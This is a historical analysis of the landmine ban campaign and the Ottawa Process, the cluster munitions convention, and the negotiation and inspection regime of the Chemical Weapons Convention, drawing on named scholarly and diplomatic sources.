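The campaign's first legislative success was in Washington. Patrick Leahy, a Democratic senator from Vermont, had met children disabled by mines on a visit to Central America. In 1992, encouraged by Muller's foundation and Human Rights Watch, he got Congress to suspend exports of anti-personnel mines. A year later the Senate voted 100 to 0 to extend the moratorium for three years.

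The law was easy to pass because it let the American army go on using mines. It was valuable as a precedent, and other states and the United Nations modelled their own measures on it, according to Rutherford's *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (2000). Leahy also worked on foreign governments directly. In January 1993 he wrote to Handicap International to encourage France to call for a review of the existing treaty rules on mines, and France made the request that year. In 1994 President Bill Clinton told the United Nations that the world needed a ban. But Leahy never got the United States to sign one, and he spent the rest of the decade trying to stop Clinton's administration from retreating.

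### Witnesses and numbers

In May 1994, Leahy held a Senate hearing at which American mine survivors testified. The Defense Department declined to attend. One witness, Ken Rutherford, had been maimed by a mine in Somalia the year before. He later helped run the Landmine Survivors Network, became a political scientist and wrote the article just mentioned.

The campaign put people like him in front of delegates and reporters, along with the surgeons who treated them and deminers, who could explain why clearance alone would not solve the problem. Patrick Blagden, the United Nations' demining expert, calculated that bringing the situation under control would take 170,000 to 200,000 new mine clearers and more than $1 billion a year, and that accidents might kill or injure about 2,000 of the clearers annually. Rutherford thinks the survivors' testimony was perhaps the main reason the issue moved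 so fast. He has an obvious stake in that conclusion, but opponents of the ban agreed. Mike Croll, a historian of mine warfare who doubted that a ban would do any good, wrote that the suffering had caught the media's imagination.

The statistics were less sound, though some came from patient fieldwork. An investigator for Physicians for Human Rights has described reading surgical logbooks in Cambodian hospitals, talking to nurses, and extrapolating to estimate that mines had put one in 236 Cambodians in hospital. The worldwide totals were closer to guesses. An early estimate of 35 million mines in Afghanistan was later cut to 10 million, and Croll pointed out that even that many would have required Soviet forces to lay 3,000 a day for nine years. For Kuwait, the first estimate was 9 million, but a later survey found about 1.7 million.

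Rutherford, who supports the ban, concedes that many of the campaign's numbers were inflated and that journalists repeated them unchecked. Governments also repeated them. The U.S. State Department published its own estimate of 80 to 110 million mines worldwide in 1994, then lowered it to between 59 and 69 million in 1998. The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Press release* (1997) still put the total at probably over one hundred million. Critics did not seriously question the figures until the months before the signing, when it was too late to matter. The campaign was lucky, because an opponent who had done Croll's arithmetic in 1994 could have damaged its credibility as a source of facts.

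### The argument from existing law

International humanitarian law, the body of rules on the conduct of war, requires armies to distinguish between soldiers and civilians. It also forbids attacks likely to do more harm to civilians than the military gain can justify. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines break both rules by their nature. Santa Clara University's *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace* gives her usual version of the argument: once the soldier who laid it has walked away, a mine cannot tell another soldier from a grandmother collecting firewood. If the campaigners were right, governments only had to apply a principle they had already signed up to, rather than accept a new one.

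Robert Sherman of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that no shell, bomb or missile can tell a child from a soldier either, and nobody proposed to ban those. This is a fair reply to the slogan, but it does not refute the argument against mines. A gunner chooses a target and a moment, and can at least check who is there. The person who lays a mine leaves the victim to set it off, perhaps years later, and so cannot weigh the civilian harm against the military gain at all. Sherman himself accepted that this "time factor" left many civilian casualties after a war.

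The framing also moved the debate away from whether mines were useful, a question on which generals were the experts. The ICBL never denied that mines could be useful, but argued that their value was limited and the harm they did was much greater, and it looked for soldiers who would say the same. In March 1996 the ICRC, the committee that Dunant had helped to found, published a study of how armies had actually used anti-personnel mines. It concluded that the "appalling humanitarian consequences" far outweighed their military utility, and more than ten serving and retired commanders from nine countries endorsed it. On 3 April Muller's foundation bought a full page of the *New York Times* for a letter from fifteen retired officers urging Clinton to support a ban. One of them was Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War. South Africa's defence minister,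 Joe Modise, told Rutherford that Schwarzkopf's support had greatly influenced his own government's decision.

### Why the talks in Geneva failed

The existing rules, in a 1980 protocol to the CCW, restricted how armies could use mines but did not ban them. By 1995 only 52 states had ratified the convention. The review that France had requested opened in Vienna in September 1995, adjourned in October without agreement, and resumed in Geneva in 1996.

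The conference could not have produced a ban, because it worked by consensus and any state could block one. More than 40 states wanted a ban by the end, but Russia, India, China and the United States said they still needed mines. The delegates therefore discussed technical improvements, and on 3 May 1996 they adopted an amended protocol. It extended the rules to civil wars and prohibited mines that metal detectors cannot find, but allowed states to put off compliance for nine years. Outside marked areas, it permitted only mines that destroy or disarm themselves after a time. It also defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, and the ICRC feared that a government could exempt almost any mine by claiming another primary purpose for it. The protocol's adoption was in doubt until Pakistan dropped its opposition at the end.

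Meanwhile the ICBL had begun circulating a "good guy" list of states that favoured a ban, partly to embarrass the others, and asked the listed states to meet as a group. They met three times in Geneva that spring. Williams recalls that the meetings felt tentative, and that some campaigners suspected governments of wanting to take over the process to weaken it. At the last meeting, on the day the review conference closed, Canada offered to host a conference in the autumn for states that wanted a ban.

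### Axworthy's invitation

When Axworthy became foreign minister in January 1996, Canada was already committed to a ban and working with campaigners. His predecessor, André Ouellet, had made the commitment in 1995, as Prime Minister Jean Chrétien acknowledged in his speech at the signing, which the Privy Council Office published. Canadian campaigners had set up a telephone information line, organised letters to officials and recruited the singer Bruce Cockburn. The foreign ministry had put some of these campaigners on its delegation to the CCW talks.

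The conference opened in Ottawa on 3 October 1996. Its organisers had prevented obstruction through what one of Axworthy's advisers called "self-selection". They circulated the final declaration in advance, and states that could accept it came as participants while the rest could only observe. Fifty states took part and another 24 observed, including Russia and India. According to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines*, 48 of them agreed to the declaration, which called for a binding ban at the earliest possible date. The United States joined in but would not accept a deadline, a speaker at the Wilson Center later explained.

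In his closing speech on 5 October 1996, Axworthy invited every government to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. He had not consulted most of those present, which broke the convention that a host does not commit guests to something they have not discussed. The ICRC's president, the UN secretary-general and the ICBL endorsed the invitation at once, but even the governments that really wanted a ban were "horrified", according to Williams. There was also a good chance that the effort would fail publicly. Maslen and Herby, who belonged to the ICRC's delegation at the later negotiations, write in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) that only about 50 governments then supported a worldwide ban, and that most observers considered the amended protocol the strictest agreement possible.

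The invitation worked because the delegates had just endorsed a declaration calling for a treaty as soon as possible, and could hardly object in public to a date for it. Axworthy had also promised nothing that depended on unwilling states, so the signing could go ahead even if Russia or China stayed away.

This is the most complete form of forum change, since Canada both moved the talks out of the CCW and made new rules for them. If a sponsor state moves a negotiation but then admits everyone on equal terms and waits for consensus, it will meet the same objections as before.

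### From the Austrian draft to Oslo

Canada, Austria, Norway, Belgium, Switzerland, Ireland, Mexico, South Africa and a few others formed a core group to manage the work. Austria had agreed to write the text, and within weeks it circulated a first draft that borrowed from the CWC and the CCW protocol. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly voted by 157 to none, with ten abstentions, to urge states to conclude a ban. The United States had sponsored the resolution, but it wanted the ban negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament, the standing body in Geneva that also works by consensus.

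The core group benefited from the consensus rule at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. In 1997 Mexico, itself a member of the group, blocked an attempt to put mines on the conference's agenda, arguing that nuclear disarmament should come first. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, reports from sources close to the Canadian government that Ottawa wanted this outcome, although Canada publicly supported taking up mines in Geneva. With no talks under way there, governments that wanted to be involved could only join the Ottawa Process.

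Attendance grew at each meeting. Delegates from 111 governments discussed the draft in Vienna in February 1997, and 121 came to Bonn in April to argue about verification. In May, 42 African countries met in South Africa and called for a continent free of mines. In June, 156 states went to Brussels, where 97 signed a declaration that forwarded Austria's third draft to a final conference in Oslo. Austria had revised the text after each round of comments:

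| Provision | First draft, late 1996 | Second draft, March 1997 | Treaty, September 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an anti-personnel mine | A mine "primarily designed" for a person to set off | "Primarily" removed; anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices exempt | The same, with a slightly wider definition of anti-handling device |
| Destroying stockpiles | One year, with a possible one-year delay | Three years | Four years |
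| Clearing mines in the ground | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Ten years inside minefields, no deadline elsewhere | Ten years everywhere, with extensions of up to ten years |

Williams has claimed that, perhaps for the first time, negotiations produced a treaty stronger than the initial draft. That is true of the definition, which had worried campaigners most, and of the duty to help mine victims, which the ICRC and the ICBL got into the text late. But the drafters loosened the deadlines, because heavily mined countries could not have met the early ones, and anti-handling devices, which explode if someone tampers with the mine they protect, remained legal. The drafters allowed no exceptions to the prohibition itself.

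They gave up most verification too. Germany wanted a verification system like those in disarmament treaties, while Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and others thought detailed inspections were unnecessary in a humanitarian treaty and might put states off. Rutherford (1999), in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*, explains the choice as partly tactical, because the core group wanted as many signatures as possible to offset the great powers' absence and inspections would have deterred some states. Parties must report each year on their stocks and minefields, and they can send a fact-finding mission if they doubt another party's compliance. Giving up most verification was reasonable for mines, though it would not be for nuclear weapons, because a state that cheated on mines could not threaten another's survival.

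### The American requests

The Oslo conference opened on 1 September 1997 under Jacob Selebi, South Africa's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament. If consensus proved impossible, a two-thirds majority could decide, and only states that had endorsed the Brussels declaration could vote. The United States had announced two weeks earlier that it would take part in full. Its delegation brought a package of five requests, to be accepted or refused together:

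- **Korea.** An exception for mines in South Korea, where a United Nations command under an American general faced the North.
- **Mixed systems.** A change in the definition of an anti-personnel mine, to permit weapons that scatter anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together.
- **Delay.** A later date for the treaty to take effect.
- **Withdrawal.** A right to leave in a national emergency.
- **Verification.** More intensive checks on compliance.

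Mixed systems mattered to the army because the anti-personnel mines stop enemy soldiers from lifting the anti-tank mines. The Americans proposed to call an anti-personnel mine an anti-handling device if it lay "near" an anti-tank mine, which would have made it legal. One negotiator told Velin that this was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow".

Several governments, including Australia, Germany and Spain, would have accepted parts of the package, but the African delegations would not. They made up about a third of the participants, so together they could deny any amendment a two-thirds majority, and some came from the most heavily mined countries in the world. Late in the conference, Chrétien telephoned Clinton to discuss dropping every American request except a long deferral. The ICBL and the governments most opposed to concessions denounced the idea, and the United States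 withdrew its proposals when it saw that it would lose.

Selebi never called a vote, though everyone knew he could. Instead, he and his assistants judged where most delegations stood. Rutherford argues that the possibility of a vote was enough to discourage delegations from proposing changes unless they already had wide support. Under the CCW's rules, the United States could have stopped the conference over any of its requests.

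It is harder to say whether the conference should have given way. A treaty with a Korean exception might have brought in the United States, the largest military power. Leahy replied at the time that a treaty works by stigmatising the weapon, and that it cannot do so with "different standards for different nations". Delegates also told Velin that no concession would have brought in Russia or China, so giving way would have gained only one signature. Even that was uncertain, because the conference considered a general transition period and the Americans found it insufficient. One senior source disagreed, and thought the treaty's loose verification and its definition of a mine had ended the prospect of Russia, China and India joining.

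The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September. On 3 and 4 December, 122 states signed it in Ottawa, including every member of NATO except the United States and Turkey.

### Why governments changed their positions

As late as 1994, every government accepted that anti-personnel mines were legal weapons. *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), by the political scientist Richard Price, describes how campaigners changed that. They created the issue by collecting information that governments lacked, and they built networks that extended into ministries. They attached the new rule to older norms, such as the protection of civilians and the revulsion against chemical weapons, a technique Price calls grafting. They also reversed the burden of proof, so that governments had to publicly justify keeping mines instead of campaigners having to justify a ban. Once a respectable number of states had changed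 sides, others followed in a norm cascade.

Rutherford's account overlaps with Price's but draws on research on the news media. He argues that campaigners used statistics and survivors to get people to think about mines, and also influenced them to see mines as a humanitarian rather than a military problem. His best evidence for the second effect is how awkwardly opponents argued. Governments that wanted to keep mines almost never disputed the suffering. They expressed concern for the victims and defended the weapon in the same statement, which sounded incoherent, and the Clinton administration resorted to renaming its mines.

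An individual seems to have mattered most in Britain. Diana, Princess of Wales, visited minefields in Angola with the British Red Cross in January 1997 and called for a ban, which was not government policy. One official called her a "loose cannon". Britain had signed by December, and Rutherford gives her much of the credit, but his own chronology suggests a smaller part. The Labour Party, which had put a ban in its election programme, took office in May. It first announced that it would reserve a right to use mines in exceptional circumstances, then dropped the reservation under pressure from British organisations and the princess. She probably helped to bring about that change, but she had joined the cause three months after Axworthy's invitation. Her death on 31 August, the day before the Oslo conference opened, brought reporters to a negotiation in which the main positions were already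 fixed.

Public opinion did not by itself decide which governments signed the ban. A 1996 Gallup survey of 21 countries asked people whether they wanted their government to sign one. Support was lowest in Japan (58 per cent) and the United States (60 per cent), and was much higher in India (82 per cent) and Russia (83 per cent). Of these four, only Japan signed. Opinion presumably counts for more where campaigners can organise and a minister is willing to listen, as in Canada and South Africa. In South Africa, members of the campaign had been allies of the new government in the struggle against apartheid.

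The main objection to both accounts is that most states did not depend on anti-personnel mines, so the campaigners may only have persuaded them to give up something they could spare. Rutherford himself provides evidence for this. In March 1999, 71 per cent of states in the Middle East and North Africa and 60 per cent in the Asia-Pacific region remained outside the treaty, compared with 17 per cent in Africa and 6 per cent in the Americas. He counts only four holdouts in Europe and Central Asia, which is too few, because Russia, Turkey, Finland, Estonia and Latvia had all stayed out. Finland, Estonia and Latvia border Russia, so their absence supports the objection. All three joined later and are among the states that have since left.

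Sympathetic writers have said much the same. Faure-Brac, in *The Ottawa Process*, lists as one of the campaign's advantages that mines were not vital to armies or economies. A paper of lessons for campaigners with the same main title suggests that the Canadian government chose the cause partly for glory and partly for practicality.

Rutherford answers that the signatories included eight of the twelve biggest producers and exporters of the previous thirty years, among them Italy, France and Britain. He adds that the number of countries making mines fell from 54 to 16. Those governments gave up an industry and a standard weapon, even if they could defend themselves without it. He also points to restraint by non-signatories, such as the export moratoria in Russia and China. This is weaker evidence of the treaty's effect, since the American moratorium that others copied came five years before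 the treaty.

The objection better explains who signed than why there was a treaty to sign. Mines were no more useful to Belgium in 1985 than in 1995, when it became the first country to ban them by law, yet nobody proposed a treaty in 1985. The end of the Cold War partly explains the change, because relief organisations could get into mined countries and allies of the superpowers were freer to disagree with them. The campaign, rather than the end of the Cold War, explains why mines were chosen over other neglected causes, but it succeeded with governments that gave up little by agreeing.

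### Cluster munitions and a second use of the method

Campaigners soon tried the same approach on other problems, and later on autonomous weapons, with varied results. Brem and Rutherford note that the ICBL's demand for a ban with no exceptions, reservations or loopholes did not suit small arms, which police forces and armies use legitimately every day. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions was the closest repetition of the approach.

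A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of smaller explosives over a wide area. Some fail to explode and lie on the ground, where they are as dangerous as mines. Human Rights Watch, Handicap International and other veterans of the landmine campaign helped found the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2003. Governments paid more attention after the 2006 war in southern Lebanon, where Israel fired up to four million submunitions, most of them in the last three days of fighting.

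That November the parties to the CCW could not agree even to negotiate a ban. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, then invited willing states to a separate conference, as Axworthy had done. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 of the 49 governments present promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Further meetings followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and only states that endorsed a declaration at Wellington could take part fully in the final talks. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted the convention, again under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote and again without holding one. Ninety-four signed it in Oslo that December. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not join.

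The campaigners needed a new argument against cluster munitions, because a mine is set off by its victim, while a soldier aims a cluster munition at a target and expects it to explode on arrival. They had to show that cluster munitions did unacceptable harm both during an attack, by covering too large an area, and afterwards, by leaving unexploded bomblets behind. Several governments with modern stocks replied that more reliable weapons would solve the problem. Britain in particular wanted to keep the M85, a bomblet that was supposed to destroy itself if it failed to explode. Norwegian People's Aid, a demining organisation, worked with Norway's defence research institute and a British explosives specialist to check how the M85 had performed in Lebanon. They found that about one in ten had failed, when tests had suggested about one in a hundred. During the Dublin conference, Prime Minister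 Gordon Brown overruled his defence ministry and gave up the M85.

The definition was also harder to write. In the Oslo declaration of 2007, governments had promised to prohibit only those cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians", without specifying which ones did. Campaigners pressed for a ban on the whole category, so that any government wanting an exception would have to justify it. They largely succeeded, but the treaty excludes weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic means of destroying and deactivating itself. The drafters reasoned that such weapons do not have the effects that justified the ban.

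The campaigners lost on joint operations. When Canada ratified the Mine Ban Treaty, it said its soldiers could serve alongside forces that used mines without this counting as assistance. America's allies now wanted that protection written into the cluster munitions convention. The coalition opposed it, but the convention expressly lets its parties join military operations with states that still use the weapons. Without that clause, several NATO members would probably not have signed.

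## Negotiators, industry and the inspection system for chemical weapons

The drafters of the Mine Ban Treaty left out most inspections so that more states would sign, but the negotiators of the CWC could not. A country that hid a few hundred tonnes of nerve gas would have a serious advantage over neighbours that had destroyed theirs, so governments wanted proof that the others had disarmed. The talks began in Geneva in 1968 and lasted until 1992, mainly because governments disagreed over what would count as proof.

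The norm was much older. Poison gas had caused more than a million casualties in the First World War, and the Geneva Protocol banned its use in 1925. But many of the major powers reserved the right to retaliate with gas, which reduced the ban to a promise not to use it first. They also kept producing gas weapons. At the end of the Cold War, the Soviet Union held 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States 29,000, according to Kenyon's *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century*.

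### The talks before 1984

When the BWC's parties separated biological weapons from chemical ones in 1972, they promised to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. Over the next six years, delegations in Geneva submitted about 60 papers. The Soviet Union and its allies adapted the text of the BWC, which has no inspectors. Britain proposed declarations and strong verification in 1976. Western governments insisted on on-site inspections, which the Soviet bloc called a cover for spying.

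American and Soviet officials also met privately between 1976 and 1980. They never produced the joint draft they had promised, but they agreed on much of what later went into the treaty. States would declare their chemical weapons, destroy them within ten years, and accept controls on precursors, the chemicals used to make them. A state could ask to inspect another it suspected of a violation, but the other state could refuse.

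From the end of 1983 the negotiators kept a "rolling text". They left agreed passages unmarked, put rival wordings in square brackets, and used footnotes for concerns that nobody had yet turned into treaty language. A different ambassador chaired the group each year, and the rolling text preserved what earlier chairs had achieved. Rolf Ekéus of Sweden chaired in 1984, when the conference first told the group to negotiate a full convention, and again in 1987. It is hard to say which provisions owe most to him, because a chair's job was mainly to find out what others would accept and write it down.

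### Bush's draft and the Soviet reply

George H. W. Bush, then vice-president, brought a complete American draft of a chemical weapons treaty to Geneva on 18 April 1984. It would have let a state demand a short-notice inspection, which could not be refused, of any military site or other facility that a government owned or controlled. The Soviet Union dismissed it immediately. Every Soviet factory belonged to the state, so the rule would have opened all of Soviet industry to these inspections but exempted much of private American industry.

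The important addition in Bush's draft was compulsory challenge inspection. The rolling text already existed, and the private talks had settled several of the draft's main features. A chronology by the Federation of American Scientists therefore slightly overstates the draft's role when it describes it as essentially the basis of the later negotiations.

Soviet policy changed in stages. In February 1984 Moscow agreed to have inspectors present at the destruction of stockpiles. On 6 August 1987 Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told the conference that his country would accept challenge inspections without a right of refusal. That October delegates visited Shikhany, a Soviet chemical weapons base, to look at munitions and a mobile destruction unit. Mikhail Gorbachev's government was also accepting inspection in other fields, as in the treaty on medium-range missiles that it signed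 in December.

The Americans then had to consider what their own proposal would mean at home, which nobody had needed to worry about as long as Moscow was certain to refuse it. A review in Washington found that foreign inspectors might see military secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, such as those of the stealth aircraft, which had just emerged from years of hidden development.

Britain supplied much of the solution. Its officials held six practice challenge inspections at highly sensitive sites and in 1990 proposed "managed access", which lets the inspected country cover or withhold anything unrelated to chemical weapons. The United States, Britain, Australia and Japan included this in a joint proposal in July 1991. As some delegates recognized, the proposal was a retreat from inspection "anytime, anywhere", but the United States would probably not have joined a treaty without it.

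Bush made a second contribution as president in May 1991, when he gave up the American reserve of chemical weapons. Under an agreement he had signed with Gorbachev in 1990, the two countries would have reduced their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each and later to 500, and a special conference would then have decided whether to destroy the rest. France also wanted states to keep a reserve for retaliation while other countries stayed outside the treaty. Kenyon credits Bush's decision with making total destruction possible.

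### Iraq's gas attacks and Halabja

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran from 1983 until the ceasefire of August 1988. The UN secretary-general confirmed the attacks in March 1984, which gave the Geneva talks new urgency. Bush had already set out the American requirements in a speech to the conference in February 1983, so the attacks don't explain his draft.

On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked Halabja, a Kurdish town in northern Iraq, with chemical weapons and killed thousands of civilians. Kenyon writes that pictures of the massacre did much to build public support for a ban. (He wrongly implies that the massacre came after the ceasefire in the Iran-Iraq War.) In January 1989 France hosted a conference in Paris, where 149 states issued a declaration that called for the convention to be finished quickly but did not name Iraq.

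Halabja was a shock, but it had a limited effect on the talks. It brought ministers into a subject they had left to specialists, and it embarrassed the chemical industry, because Western companies had sold Iraq some of the precursors. It cannot have persuaded the Soviet Union to accept inspection, since Shevardnadze had announced Soviet acceptance seven months earlier. It also resolved none of the technical disputes, and the negotiators needed almost another four and a half years to finish the treaty.

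The Gulf War of 1991 affected the great powers more directly. American, British and French troops faced an army that had recently used gas, and Iraqi missiles threatened cities in the region. Iraq did not use its chemical weapons, but Bush abandoned the American reserve within three months of the end of the fighting.

### Why chemical manufacturers supported the treaty

A ban on landmines affected a few arms makers, but a verifiable ban on chemical weapons had to cover ordinary factories, because many precursors also go into products such as ink and pesticides. Most of these factories were privately owned, by companies ranging from multinationals to firms with a handful of employees. Governments would need new laws to let inspectors in, and a hostile industry could have blocked those laws.

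Industry leaders decided early on to support the treaty. Kenyon says they did so for public relations, because they needed to show that they had nothing to do with chemical weapons. Supporting it also put little of their income at risk, since almost none came from weapons. They mainly feared that inspectors would interrupt production or leak trade secrets, and negotiators could address both concerns. The International Atomic Energy Agency had been inspecting civil nuclear plants for years, which gave negotiators a working model to copy.

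Governments held trial inspections to find a procedure that would give inspectors enough access without seriously disrupting the plant. In 1985 Australia held what its former foreign minister Gareth Evans calls the first practice inspection of a chemical plant, with the help of Bob Mathews, a defence scientist. American officials ran one at a private plant in February 1989, and the Soviet Union and others followed.

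That year James Baker, the American secretary of state, telephoned Evans from an aircraft over the Atlantic. Evans (2014) recalls in *Honoring Bob Mathews* that Baker asked whether Australia could revive the talks and win over the world's chemical companies. In September Evans chaired a conference in Canberra that brought together officials from 66 countries and the main chemical producers. Industry representatives publicly backed a ban and agreed to keep working with the negotiators on how to check compliance.

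The Canberra conference did not settle which factories inspectors would visit. In 1992 delegates were still divided between a "deep and narrow" system, which would examine a few dangerous plants closely, and a "broad and shallow" one, which would cover much of the industry. But the conference and the trials had narrowed the dispute to the scope of inspections, and few people still argued that inspectors should be kept out of private factories.

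### Evans, von Wagner and the final text

In January 1992 the conference instructed its chemical weapons committee to aim for a final agreement that year and appointed Adolf von Wagner, a German ambassador, as chairman. The rolling text was still full of brackets, which marked disputed wording. On 19 March Evans presented an Australian draft without brackets. A small team of diplomats, with Mathews as its scientific adviser, had kept all the agreed wording and written compromises for the disputed parts.

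Evans (1993) later said at a book launch that "this strategy worked", referring to the draft and its accompanying plan for finishing the talks. In 2014 he went further and said that without Mathews there would be no convention, though he was speaking at a ceremony to honour Mathews, where one would expect some generosity. The American government welcomed the draft as a way to speed up the talks but disagreed with parts of it.

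Von Wagner issued a complete draft on 22 June and explained it article by article four days later. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992) shows how many people contributed to the draft. He credits an Indonesian ambassador with the compromise on weapons abandoned abroad, which mattered to China because Japan had left large quantities there in 1945. A Hungarian, Tibor Tóth, handled the seats on the governing council. French, Iranian and Argentine diplomats worked on destruction, and an Australian chaired the group on verification. Von Wagner wrote that on most subjects he only had to record what delegations had agreed or nearly agreed.

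He had to invent solutions for the rest. Delegations disagreed widely about how long a state should have to prepare for a challenge inspection. Some would allow a few hours, others 72 or 144 hours, and one proposal allowed six months. They also disagreed about the council's power to stop an inspection. One group wanted the council to approve each request by a two-thirds vote, while others thought that only a unanimous council should be able to block one. Von Wagner's solution was to let an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the council voted against it within 12 hours.

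Russia caused a more serious problem in February, when its foreign minister said it might be unable to destroy its stocks within ten years. Von Wagner sent Moscow a list of questions and had received no answers by June. He kept the ten-year deadline but allowed a slower start, and let the full membership grant an extension under strict conditions. He also postponed part of the decision on the scope of industrial inspection, so that visits to the least dangerous category of plants would begin only in the fourth year.

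Evans's draft probably made it easier for delegations to accept a clean text from the chairman in June, because it had shown in March that one was possible. But delegations could not treat an Australian minister's text as neutral. Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts for *Evolution of Treaties* and found that a chair often writes the final compromise, but can do so only if all sides regard the chair as fair.

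The United States accepted von Wagner's draft on 23 July. Many developing countries still objected to the Australia Group, through which industrial countries restrict exports of precursors, because they suspected it of protecting commercial advantages. As part of the final bargain, Australia promised on the group's behalf to review those controls, aiming to lift them for states that complied with the treaty. The conference sent the text to the United Nations on 3 September, and 130 states signed it in Paris in January 1993.

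### Robinson and Meselson's briefings

Julian Perry Robinson, a British chemist at the University of Sussex, worked with Meselson for almost half a century. The Nation's *The Fight to Ban Chemical Warfare Helped Us Battle Covid-19* describes them lobbying Congress and Parliament, advising officials and building a large archive. American officials trusted Robinson enough that in the 1970s one visited him in London before seeing the British government, which annoyed the Foreign Office. Robinson and Meselson ran the Harvard Sussex Program, whose quarterly bulletin gave negotiators a place to argue in public. In December 1990, for example, Graham Cooper, the British delegation's technical adviser, used it to discuss how far challenge inspections should reach (Cooper (1990), in *Inspections on Request*).

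A letter in the Meselson CBW Archive describes one briefing. In February 1992 the two men sent delegations a paper on riot control agents, such as tear gas. They warned that if the treaty exempted all non-lethal chemicals, armies could develop a new generation of incapacitating weapons. R. S. Morris of the Australian delegation agreed in a reply on 6 April. He admitted that Evans's draft contained such an exemption and suggested narrowing it by inserting the word "exclusively". He also noted that the Americans would have to change their policy.

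In the last week of the June negotiations, delegates nearly agreed on a rule that would bar states from using riot control agents "as a method of warfare" but still allow police to use them. In his note, von Wagner credited the solution largely to a paper by twelve delegations. Robinson and Meselson had identified the loophole early and convinced at least one influential delegation that it was real, but the surviving letter does not show that they proposed the solution.

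### How the inspection system works

The CWC defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so the ban covers even poisons that nobody has invented yet. Any toxic chemical or precursor counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and its type and quantity fit that use.

Inspectors cannot check every chemical, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules, which rank chemicals by risk. Each state must make its first declarations within 30 days of joining. They cover any weapons, the plants that made them, and the parts of its chemical industry described here:

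| Category | Examples | What a state must declare | How inspectors check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and close precursors with almost no peaceful use | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | All production. One small facility may make up to a tonne a year in total; a few others may make up to 10 kilograms | Regular inspection, with instruments on site at the small facility |
| Schedule 2: precursors with limited civil uses | Thiodiglycol, a solvent | Sites that make, process or consume more than 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Routine inspections under an agreement for each site |
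| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Sites that make more than 30 tonnes | Inspections of randomly chosen sites |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | Sites that make more than 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Inspections of randomly chosen sites, from the fourth year |

The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. They seal declared weapons, return to check the seals, and stay at the destruction plant while it is working. Governments accepted this part of the inspection system fairly easily, because it affected only states that had chemical weapons and mostly took inspectors to military sites.

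The treaty limits random inspections across the two lower categories of industrial site to a combined annual total of three plus 5 per cent of a country's declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites could receive eight inspections a year. At that rate a factory can go for years without a visit, so the system relies more on deterrence than on detection. Evans credits Mathews with persuading reluctant delegations to include these two categories.

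### One factory's inspections

Suppose a company makes 400 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and sells it to manufacturers of printing ink. Thiodiglycol is also a precursor of mustard gas, so it is on Schedule 2, and the threshold for declaring it is one tonne. The steps are as follows:

1. **Declaration.** The company reports its production to the national authority, the office that every party must set up for the treaty, and the authority informs the OPCW. To protect the company's business, the declaration gives the quantity only as a broad range. An ink maker that uses more than a tonne must declare too.
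2. **First visit.** Inspectors look at the plant and work out with the government a facility agreement, which sets out where they may go and how they will conduct later inspections. Their access centres on the plant that makes thiodiglycol, and the company's other production lines on the site stay largely private.
3. **Later visits.** Inspectors arrive at short notice and compare the books with the tanks. If the company made 400 tonnes, sold 360, has 35 in storage and lost 5 as waste, the figures balance. If it can produce invoices for only 300 tonnes, it has to explain the other 60. Inspectors may also take samples to check that nobody has made mustard gas there.
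4. **Report.** The OPCW classifies the information it has collected and limits which of its staff may see it.

If the figures balance and the samples are clean, the company goes on selling thiodiglycol. The inspection gives good evidence about this plant, but it cannot reveal a second, undeclared plant.

### Challenge inspections and managed access

The treaty allows challenge inspections of undeclared plants. If a government suspects that its neighbour is making mustard gas in a warehouse, it can send a request to the head of the OPCW and to the Executive Council, which has 41 members. Blocking the inspection takes 31 votes, so abstaining has the same effect as voting to let it go ahead.

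The accused state may learn the location only 12 hours before the inspectors land. It can propose a different boundary for the site and has the final say if there is no agreement within 24 hours. Starting 12 hours after the inspectors land, it must record every vehicle that leaves the site, and it must bring the team to the boundary within 36 hours of landing. The inspectors then negotiate with the state over what they will see inside. The state may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, switch off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the three schedules. It may also let the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening them all.

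The state normally has up to 48 hours to prepare, and never more than 120. Five days is enough to move drums or documents, so critics of managed access had good reason to worry. But the team can watch the exits, and a state that keeps something from the inspectors must still make every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way. Kenyon argues that political pressure will push an honest government to open more than the rules require. This is plausible for a government that cares about its reputation, but much less so for one that expects to be condemned anyway.

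### The Senate vote of 1997

In November 1993 President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate, where ratification needed a two-thirds majority. After the Republicans won control in 1994, Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, then came out against the treaty, and in September 1996 the administration called off a vote it expected to lose.

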